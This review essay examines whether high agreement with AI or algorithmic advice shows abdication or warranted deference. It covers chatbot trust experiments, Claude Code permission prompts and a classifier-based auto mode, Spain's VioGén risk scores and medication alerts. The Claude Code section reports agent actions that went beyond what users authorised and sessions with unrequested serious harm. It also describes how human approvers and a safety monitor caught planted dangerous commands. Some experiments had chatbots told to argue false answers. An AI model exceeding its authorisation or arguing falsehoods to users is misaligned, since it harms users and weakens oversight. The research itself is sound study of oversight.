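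Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. Participants became more accurate on tasks with a right answer, and a version instructed to be more agreeable brought people together less. An agreeable chatbot may therefore do less harm to decisions than the rule experiment suggests. The agreement rate is still hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the chatbot or the chatbot toward the person. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the chatbot recommends without being given the person's view.

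### Overriding to look competent

An agreement rate can't prove abdication when it is high or good judgment when it is low. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), workers override an algorithm to impress their manager, even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

In the model, a worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur. He has his own forecast and can see the algorithm's. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's final forecast and the outcome, but doesn't know whether the worker is high-skilled or low-skilled. In Weitzner's numerical example, a low-skilled worker's own forecasts are right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm's 60 per cent and a high-skilled worker's 62 per cent. Half of the workers are high-skilled, and each worker knows his own skill level.

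The company would do best if low-skilled workers followed the algorithm and high-skilled workers used their own forecasts. But then a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, so low-skilled workers would start overriding the algorithm too, to appear skilled.

Weitzner shows that low-skilled workers who disagree with the algorithm sometimes follow it and sometimes keep their own forecast, in proportions that make both choices equally good for their reputation. In the example, they follow it in only about 1.5 per cent of disagreements. A low-skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm in 49 per cent of cases and so overrides it in about 48 per cent. A high-skilled worker disagrees in 47.6 per cent of cases and overrides it in all of them. The manager would see almost the same override rate from both. The workers' final forecasts are right 58.5 per cent of the time on average,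 so the company would do better to use the algorithm alone.

Real workers presumably care about more than their reputation, and they may not know how skilled they are. The model shows that overriding advice can be a rational way to protect a reputation, but it doesn't show how often people override advice for that reason.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether concern about reputation affects real workers. He hired 450 freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results and help decide who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the reviewer would see only their accuracy, while others knew the reviewer would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

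Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases when their switching was private and 26.2 per cent when the reviewer could see how often they switched. With the reviewer watching, their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't become better at choosing which recommendations to accept. Someone who saw only the lower switch rate might have thought these workers were exercising more independent judgment.

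Telling workers that the reviewer already knew about their strong record didn't remove the effect. Their worry was also realistic. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, the workers penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they had a financial incentive to favour accurate colleagues.

The workers mostly feared that relying on AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their judgment. This differs slightly from the fear in Weitzner's model, which is of seeming to lack skill. In a workplace where using AI looks modern and efficient, concern about reputation could instead push people to accept more recommendations.

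### What a rate can rule out

Agreement rates are more informative if we know how often the advisor was right. Suppose judges follow 97 of 100 recommendations and the advisor was right on 90. Even if they followed all 90 right answers, the other seven recommendations they followed must have been wrong. They therefore followed at least seven of the advisor's ten errors, or 70 per cent. In general, when the agreement rate is higher than the advisor's accuracy:

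minimum share of errors followed = (agreement rate − advisor's accuracy) / (100% − advisor's accuracy)

This calculation works for any number of options and doesn't require knowing which recommendations were wrong. Similarly, if judges follow only 80 recommendations when 90 are right, they must have rejected at least ten right ones.

If reviewers agree with 97 per cent of an advisor's recommendations and the advisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewers catch at most three in ten of its errors, so their organisation can't claim that they catch most of them. If they reject recommendations at random, they catch only about 3 per cent of the errors.

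The minimum number of errors a person must have followed is less useful when agreement is only slightly higher than accuracy. Of the 100 recommendations, 90 were right. Ana and Ben each followed 92, so each must have followed at least two of the ten wrong ones. Ana followed three of them and Ben followed all ten.

The result also depends heavily on the advisor's accuracy in the same cases. If the advisor was right in 95 of the 100 cases instead of 90, judges who followed its advice in 97 could have followed as few as two of its five errors. The accuracy figure from the manufacturer's tests may be too high or too low for the cases an office handles. Even a correct long-run figure is unreliable for a small batch, since an advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time can easily get from 84 to 96 cases right out of 100.

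Following errors does not amount to abdication either. Some of the seven may be mistakes the judges would have made anyway, and Carla followed all ten on good evidence.

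## Which experiments come closer to telling them apart?

Carla's warranted deference looked the same as Dev's abdication until their advisor got worse. Experimenters can create a similar situation by giving some judges a reliable advisor and others an unreliable one. If both groups follow the advice equally often, their reliance doesn't depend on how reliable the advisor is.

A judge can respond to an advisor's quality by learning from its record or by noticing that a particular answer is wrong. Some people may be able to do only one of these. Carla, for example, would notice a bad record but had no way to tell when a particular answer was wrong.

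### Chatbots with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments on conversations with chatbots. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

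The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. A "helpful" chatbot argued for the right answer in all four, a "mixed" one in two and an "unhelpful" one in none. Participants who got feedback learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the chatbot's answer.

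| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people, unsure of their answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people, unsure of their answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only, confident and right) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only, confident and right) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied more on a chatbot that was more reliable. Without feedback, they followed the chatbot about as often whether it had been wrong four times or right four times. The difference between the two rates, 38 and 48 per cent, was not statistically significant.

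In the third experiment, participants had answered the fifth question correctly with about 95 per cent confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. So 67 per cent of the people with a helpful chatbot gave up a correct answer because of the chatbot's argument. Any measure based on outcomes would count this as over-reliance.

Following the chatbot may still have been good reasoning. The feedback had shown these people that the chatbot was right four times out of four, and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. After four successes, and with nothing else known, a common estimate is that the chatbot is right five times in six. Suppose one of them uses that estimate and thinks her own confident answers are right half the time. If their errors are independent, the chatbot has an 83 per cent chance of being right when they disagree. Following it would be warranted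 deference, even though its answer in this case is wrong.

The 61 per cent who followed the unhelpful chatbot in the first experiment are harder to defend. They had seen it fail four times out of four, and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. On a two-option question, that record is a reason to choose the opposite of what the chatbot advises. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of participants would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their first answers, but the actual figure was significantly higher.

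Some of them may have ignored the record because they found the argument convincing. In the third experiment, other participants saw only a line stating the chatbot's answer. With feedback, 25 per cent followed a helpful chatbot and 6 per cent an unhelpful one. They responded to the record even without a conversation, but they followed the chatbot much less often than participants who had one. An argument can be a good reason to change one's mind, but across the experiments, the chatbots made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer.

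The results without feedback don't show that people had stopped judging. Participants in the first two experiments got 49 per cent of the original questions right, no better than guessing. Someone who believes chatbots are good at physics has a reason to follow one on such questions, and without feedback she has little chance to learn that this one isn't.

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback resisted many of the chatbot's false answers. Those who disagreed with it switched 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Yet by the fifth conversation, they were no more wary of a chatbot that had argued for four falsehoods. They seem to have doubted some of its answers without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

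The fourth experiment compared chatbots with people. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Participants' final answers matched the chatbot's 83 per cent of the time and the human advisor's 65 per cent. These are agreement rates, because they include conversations in which the advisor took the participant's side from the start. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed, and participants switched to its answer at these rates:

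| Advisor | After a helpful record | After a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90% | 55% |
| Person | 51% | 45% |

Participants responded to the chatbot's record but not significantly to the human advisor's. This doesn't mean they judged people less carefully. The human advisors also had to argue for assigned answers, about half the time against their own view, and many explained them badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the chatbot. A participant who heard a poor explanation of a right answer had some reason to give the advisor little credit for it.

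People also followed the chatbot before it had any record. In the first conversation, 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. After it had built a helpful record, 90 per cent did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting chatbots and lose that trust when they see errors. This initial trust isn't abdication if it comes from good experience with other chatbots, but the experimenters didn't measure that experience.

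Experiments of this kind can show that a judge will stop following a bad advisor, which is part of warranted deference. They don't show what she initially based her reliance on. For example, the odds that participants switched were about 2.5 times as high when the chatbot flattered them in its opening message, after adjusting for how they had begun the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the switches, but it would be a poor reason to follow advice.

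The advisors' records were also extreme. Anyone who sees the right answers can tell an advisor who is always right from one who is always wrong. If an advisor's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent, a judge would see an average of three errors in 20 cases instead of one, and even a careful judge might attribute the difference to chance.

### Hidden errors and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied a chatbot's accuracy from one question to the next. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

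Most participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with the chatbot opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

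People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened it. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall, at 77.0 per cent compared with 65.3 per cent, although it was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Cognitive surrender is close to abdication, but it can also include warranted deference, as when someone adopts an answer without checking it because she has good evidence that the source is reliable.

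The experiments measured what participants answered, not how carefully they checked the chatbot. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender (73.2 per cent of these cases) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7 per cent). In the other 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong. Under this rule, someone who worked through the puzzle and checked the chatbot's explanation but missed the mistake would be counted as surrendering, while someone who solved the puzzle first and then opened the chat out of curiosity would be counted as offloading.

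Some of the people who "followed" the chatbot would also have made the same mistake alone, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones. Participants gave no first answer, so nobody can count these people directly, but a rough calculation is possible. People without the chatbot were wrong on 54.2 per cent of the puzzles. If those who opened it would have done equally badly, and every mistake would have been the tempting answer, the share who switched to a wrong answer is:

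(0.798 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) ≈ 0.56

If none of them would have given the tempting answer alone, the share is 80 per cent. The true figure is probably in between. The same calculation for right advice gives 87 per cent. So people often switched to wrong answers, but the follow rate probably overstates how often the chatbot misled them.

Even people who switched without checking may have been reasonable. They could expect to solve fewer than half the puzzles alone, and nobody had told them about the hidden instructions. If they thought a popular chatbot would solve 90 per cent of such puzzles, following it was sensible unless something looked wrong. Their higher confidence would be sensible for the same reason. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a more accurate system may even be the best strategy.

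Access to this unreliable chatbot didn't make people less accurate overall. Averaging the 71.0 and 31.5 per cent gives about 51 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone. People with the chatbot lost accuracy on the puzzles it got wrong but gained more on the ones it got right.

The third experiment partly tests whether people could have caught the errors. It divided 450 people into two groups. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The other got neither payment for accuracy nor feedback.

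| | No incentive or feedback | Incentive and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct on the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected more wrong advice and followed more right advice, so they had not just become more suspicious of all advice. At least some of the errors were detectable, and people without incentives had accepted them. This weakens the argument that people without incentives followed the chatbot because they could not notice its mistakes.

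The experiment doesn't refute the defence, because it introduced payment and feedback together, and the two support different conclusions. If payment made the difference, people could have checked the answers all along but hadn't thought it worth the effort. If feedback made the difference, people relied on the chatbot until they saw evidence of its mistakes and then became more careful, as someone with good grounds for relying on it should. Jones and colleagues found that feedback alone can change reliance even when participants earn nothing for accuracy. Separating the effects in this experiment would require two more groups, one with only payment and one with only feedback.

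People with incentives and feedback also got more puzzles right without help, so they were probably less likely to make the chatbot's mistakes on their own. That could explain some of the increase in rejected advice. They still followed 57.7 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and having it no longer helped them on average. They solved 63.3 per cent of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 64.2 per cent without it.

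These people are more likely to have abdicated than those in the first experiment, because many must have learned that following the chatbot could lead to a wrong answer. But some may have checked its explanation and found it persuasive. To find out who checked, an experimenter could ask people to show their working, or plant an answer that anyone who read it would reject, as in tests that slip a harmful command into a queue of commands awaiting approval.

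In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed less of the wrong advice, which suggests that spotting the errors took ability as well as effort. People who said they trusted AI more followed more of the wrong advice. This could mean that they checked it less, but it doesn't show whether their trust came from evidence.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

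A judge can lose accuracy by following advice too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, separates these losses by comparing real judges with an ideal judge who makes the best use of all the available information.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture. The system is right about 54 of the 60 clear scans but only 12 of the 40 blurred ones. Because there are only two possible answers, the doctor is right about the other 6 clear scans and 28 blurred ones. She would get 66 right by always following the system and 34 by always keeping her own answer.

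An ideal judge who could see whether a scan was blurred, but not which individual answers were wrong, would follow the system on every clear scan and ignore it on every blurred one. She would get 54 + 28 = 82 right. Her switch rate of 60 per cent is the appropriate level of reliance, even though she would follow six wrong answers. The usual formulas for over-reliance count those six against her.

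To separate the losses, Guo and colleagues ask how many answers an ideal judge would get right if she had to follow the advice as often as the real judge did. Reliance loss is 82 minus that score, and discrimination loss is that score minus the real judge's. The table shows three doctors who see the same scans and are equally accurate on their own. Within each kind of scan, each doctor is assumed to follow right and wrong advice equally often.

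| Scans on which she follows the system | Right answers | Best possible at that switch rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 clear, all 40 blurred | 66 | 66 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 clear, 20 blurred | 66 | 78 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 clear, 20 blurred | 58 | 82 | 0 | 24 |

The doctor in the middle row follows the system 70 times. An ideal judge who also had to follow it 70 times would do so on all 60 clear scans and 10 blurred ones, and would get 78 right. The doctor therefore loses 4 answers by following too often and 12 by following in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 16, the number of answers an ideal judge gains over always following the system, which gives 25 and 75 per cent.

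The doctor in the bottom row follows advice exactly as often as she should but has the worst results. Teaching her to treat blurred scans differently might solve her problem, but telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the system too often, but found that this accounted for little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

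In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Answering before they saw the advice brought their reliance closer to the ideal level, but they became slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow. A two-stage design may therefore make people's overall reliance look more appropriate without making them better at judging individual recommendations.

The method can't identify abdication, as the top row of the table shows. A doctor who follows all the advice has no discrimination loss, because at a switch rate of 100 per cent she isn't choosing which advice to follow. She would get the same scores whether she deferred on good evidence, like Carla, or without any, like Dev.

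Guo and colleagues also assume that people make their own prediction and consult the advice before deciding. They acknowledge that someone who accepts the advice without thinking doesn't meet this assumption, which makes their measure of reliance inaccurate. The method therefore works best for people who already use their own judgment.

Estimating the ideal score is difficult too. The fracture example has only two kinds of scan, but every hotel review or law question is different. If researchers treat each one as unique, their "ideal" judge in effect knows the answers, and real judges look worse than they should. Guo and colleagues checked their results by grouping similar cases, which tends to underestimate the ideal score, and reached the same conclusions.

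### When the judge knows something the advisor doesn't

Experimenters can also keep the advisor the same and change what the judge knows. A judge with useful information that the advisor lacks should give the advice less weight than usual. Elga's example of the woman who has secretly seeded the clouds is an extreme case. A more ordinary one is a shop manager who hears about a street festival that her sales software has no data on.

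Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend towards what they call naïve advice-weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight each time, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, summarises the consequence: people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when those insights are less valuable.

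Suppose the manager's typical error on an ordinary day is 40 sales and the software's is 20. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the software's forecast is 0.8. On days when she knows about a local event, the typical errors are reversed, and the best weight is 0.2. If the two kinds of day are equally common, a manager who always uses a weight of 0.5 has the right average weight. But her weight is wrong every day, and her typical error is 22.4 sales instead of the 17.9 she could achieve by using the best weight each day.

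An experiment that records only a judge's average weight on advice can't show whether she evaluates each forecast or follows a habit. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to give judges private information on some trials and not on others, then compare the weights. If a judge's weight doesn't change, she is probably following a habit.

The manager still uses her own estimate, so this habit isn't abdication. She may also have a reason for it, because if she doesn't know what data the software uses, she may assume that it already accounts for the festival. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this kind of problem, in which the effect of AI assistance depends partly on how much the system adds to what the person already knows. A judge therefore needs to know what information the advisor has as well as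 how accurate the advisor is.

A change in weight doesn't prove good grounds either. The manager might rely on herself more whenever she feels confident, and hearing about a festival might make her feel confident even if it has no effect on sales. An experimenter could test this by giving some judges useful information and others information that sounds just as useful but isn't, along with feedback that lets them learn whether it helps. Judges with good grounds should learn to change their weights only when the information is useful.

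### Advice without an answer key

All of these methods need right answers, which are rarely available for personal and moral decisions. Nobody can mark a person's choice between a promotion and more time with her children as correct. Researchers can still separate what an advisor recommends from the reasons it gives, and see which one matters to people.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the choice was between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The questionnaire might show that a participant valued caring for others more than achievement, so the researchers took the party to be the option her values favoured. She then saw replies from three chatbots:

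- One recommended the party because being there would show that she cared about her friend.
- One recommended the party because going would strengthen her reputation.
- One recommended staying home because caring for her friend also meant not exhausting herself.

Participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of choices, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the option they didn't favour. They picked the one that matched both their values and their favoured option in 31 per cent of choices, and the one that matched only their favoured option in 29 per cent.

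One of the three chatbots recommended the option participants didn't favour, and it was popular, which is not what we would expect if people wanted only to hear their favoured option confirmed. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view grounded in values they share. But the evidence that participants cared about the reasons is weak. The other two chatbots recommended the same option for different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The chatbot that disagreed may have been popular simply because it was the only one that did. To rule this out, the experiment needed a fourth chatbot that recommended the unfavoured option for reasons the participant didn't share.

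The researchers also asked about new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Participants declined to use any of the chatbots in 12 per cent of choices when the chatbots would only give advice, and in 38 per cent when they would act for participants on the same tasks. The preference for the chatbot that shared only their values disappeared. So people's willingness to hear advice is a poor guide to whether they would hand over the decision.

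These choices were all hypothetical, and participants never said what they themselves would do in the dilemmas. Their questionnaire answers determined which option counted as the one their values favoured, but they might have chosen differently. The experiment therefore measures which advisor people prefer, not whether advice changed their decisions or whether they had good grounds for following it.

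A closer test would record each person's decision first, then give everyone who disagreed with the chatbot the same recommendation, with good reasons for some and irrelevant ones for others. If both groups switched equally often, the reasons probably had little influence. Some people might still be deferring on good grounds, for example because the chatbot had earlier given them advice they were glad they took. An experimenter who saw only the new conversation would not know about that history.

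## What do approval and override rates at work show?

Workplaces record how often people accept advice, sometimes over millions of decisions, but they rarely record what people would have decided without it. Acceptance records are most useful when someone also knows which recommendations should have been rejected.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 per cent and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

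The rate alone can't establish that users are fatigued because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe. If fewer than 3 per cent of commands deserve rejection, users who reject 3 per cent could have caught them all.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, a much higher rate than for routine commands, so they don't accept whatever the agent proposes. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command because it depends on what the user wants, and rejecting one may just be a way to ask for changes. The difference in rejection rates is a reason to suspect that users read commands less closely, but it doesn't measure how much less.

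The approval rate also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Suppose a user approves 97 of 100 prompts while another 300 commands run unprompted. The approval rate is 97 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of all commands (397 of 400) go ahead.

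To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, on the same commands.

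| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent. If the testers had reviewed everything it let through, they would have caught only six more commands.

Unlike the approval rate, this test includes a case in which the right answer is known. It shows that most of these people were a poor safeguard, whatever their reasons. Some may have had reason to trust the agent, because they had just seen it propose dozens of harmless commands, but the evidence against this command was on the screen.

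The test doesn't show how well testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected the safe ones. They were more than four times as likely to reject a dangerous command if they rejected 3 per cent of safe ones, as ordinary users do, but could hardly tell the two apart if they rejected 13 per cent of both. Auto mode's score also needs to be compared with how often it blocks safe commands, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent. Anthropic reported in the earlier post that auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from its employees' real work.

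Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue or habit, since auto mode's results did not change with the length of the session. But some of the fall could have occurred because people who get through more than 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose at random when to show the dangerous commands.

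The testers also risked less than most users, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would not have harmed their own files. Some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. People working on their own projects could do better or worse than 13.6 per cent.

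Anthropic chose what to measure and report, and it published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, a change that also lets the agent work longer without interruption. Its earlier post was less favourable to auto mode, which missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. In that post, the company said switching was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In the August post, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

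Anthropic also looked for actual harm by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. These figures measure harm more directly than an approval rate does. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary one.

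### Where VioGén's 95 per cent comes from

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man has used a weapon. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines what protection the woman gets. Officials told The New York Times that officers accept that level about 95 per cent of the time (*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, 2024).

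The number is much older than the article. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* took it from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a non-profit group that audits algorithms. Eticas took it from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by Spain's interior ministry, also cites the thesis and puts agreement at "around 95 per cent". The officials may have had newer data, but the article doesn't give a period. The figure is best treated as historical, because its only traceable source predates the questionnaires that police adopted in 2016 and 2019 and the new version of the system, VioGén-2, that followed in 2025.

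Eticas also describes the figure in two different ways. In one passage it writes that 95 per cent of police officers chose not to alter the score, and elsewhere that the score was left unaltered in 95 per cent of cases. If every officer changed one score in twenty, officers would keep 95 per cent of scores, but no officer would have kept every score.

Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2021), in *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*, found a lower figure in a larger and more recent set of records, which covered 252,689 follow-up assessments of women whose cases entered the system between October 2016 and December 2017. Officers kept the recommended level in 86.7 per cent of assessments, raised it in 8.9 per cent and lowered it in 4.4 per cent.

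| Level the system recommended | Assessments | Lowered | Kept | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 117,379 | – | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Low | 88,000 | 5.0% | 88.4% | 6.6% |
| Medium | 39,314 | 11.7% | 82.8% | 5.5% |
| High | 5,971 | 22.9% | 75.3% | 1.8% |
| Extreme | 2,025 | 38.3% | 61.7% | – |

These officers changed about 13 per cent of levels, compared with 5 per cent in the other figure. Both figures may be correct, because officers could change levels at different rates in first assessments and in follow-ups, when they know more about the case. The overall rate also doesn't show which levels officers changed. They lowered more than a third of the extreme ratings, which carry the most protection and take up the most police time.

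### Could officers only raise the score?

González Álvarez and colleagues wrote that, in the earlier system, an officer who disagreed with a score could assign whatever level he thought right and give his reasons. The follow-up records contain 11,129 reductions. Eticas, however, says in its March 2022 audit that officers could raise a score but never lower it. Either the rule had changed by then, or the audit was mistaken.

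Under the current protocol for VioGén-2, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), officers may raise the level but not lower it, and they must base the increase on signs that the questionnaire doesn't capture. The protocol took effect on 30 June 2025.

A rule like this raises agreement without changing anyone's mind. If the officers in the follow-up study had been unable to lower a level but had otherwise made the same decisions, they would have kept 91.1 per cent of levels instead of 86.7 per cent. Agreement with extreme ratings would have been 100 per cent, because there is no higher level.

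A court case shows why a ministry might want the restriction. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 ruling in which Spain's National Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as negligible without further inquiries. This is probably the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016 and whose family won a verdict against the state in 2020. The New York Times reports that VioGén itself had rated her risk as negligible. If the cases are the same, the newspaper attributed the officers' lower rating to the software.

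Officers can also influence the level without overriding it, because they fill in the questionnaire. The current protocol lets them complete the first assessment as often as they need before sending it to the court, within 72 hours. An officer who thinks the result is too low can look for more information or reconsider a doubtful answer. If the level then rises, the record would show agreement. A careful officer should often do this, but it makes the agreement rate a poor measure of how much the score influences the police.

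Eticas reads the 95 per cent as evidence that officers are delegating their judgment to the system, and they may be. Eticas cites a 2020 study suggesting that officers relied on the score more as the pandemic added to their work, and a police union told the newspaper that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 women. But overworked officers also have a reason to accept scores they doubt. Each level comes with compulsory measures, so raising the level commits their unit to work it may not have the staff to do.

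### Did the officers' changes help?

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues appear to offer an answer by comparing the system's recommendations and the officers' final levels with an "optimal" level for each case. The officers matched it 92.5 per cent of the time and the system 80.6 per cent.

The comparison can't show that the officers improved on the system, because the researchers defined the officers' level as optimal if no new violence, threats or breaches of a court order came to light before the next assessment. Suppose the system recommends low, an officer raises it to medium, and nothing happens. The officer's level counts as correct and the system's as wrong, even if the woman would have been just as safe at the low level. If the officer had lowered the level to negligible and nothing had happened, negligible would have counted as optimal. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues point out that their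 measure depends on the officers' choice. They designed it to train a better prediction model, not to judge overrides.

Counting later attacks would not be enough either, because a higher risk level brings more protection, which is supposed to prevent the violence the system predicts. If an officer raises a woman's level and her former partner stays away, the officer may have been too cautious or may have saved her life. González Álvarez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing the questionnaire.

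The questionnaire leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* tested an earlier version on 7,147 new reports, of which 14.3 per cent led to another report. Its sensitivity was 79 per cent and its specificity 35 per cent. For every 1,000 women, that means:

- 143 suffered further violence that the police learned of, and the questionnaire had flagged 113 of them as at risk.
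- 857 did not, and the questionnaire had flagged 557 of them anyway.

If one woman who was harmed again and one who was not are picked at random, the questionnaire gives the higher score to the woman who was harmed again about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An officer who knows something about the case could often do better than advice this weak, but it is unknown whether officers did so when they changed a level.

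The killings are even harder to interpret. The New York Times found the risk scores of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56 per cent) had been rated negligible or low. At the time of the article, 83 per cent of active cases had one of those ratings. If the scores were unrelated to the danger of being killed, roughly 83 per cent of the women killed should have had those ratings too. The scores therefore seem to carry some information, though the comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years. The interior ministry also says that some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment or were killed by a different partner. The newspaper's figures don't show whether officers had accepted or changed each woman's score.

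Ujué Agudo, a researcher quoted in the article, suggests a two-stage design, in which people state their own decision before they see the algorithm's.

### Medication alerts that doctors override

Doctors, by contrast, dismiss a large share of the warnings they get from hospital prescribing systems. These warnings appear when a doctor orders a drug that might be dangerous, for instance because the patient is allergic to it.

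Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged a sample of these overrides and considered about 53 per cent appropriate, but the share varied widely with the type of alert. It was 92 per cent for allergy warnings and only 12 per cent for warnings about patients with poor kidney function.

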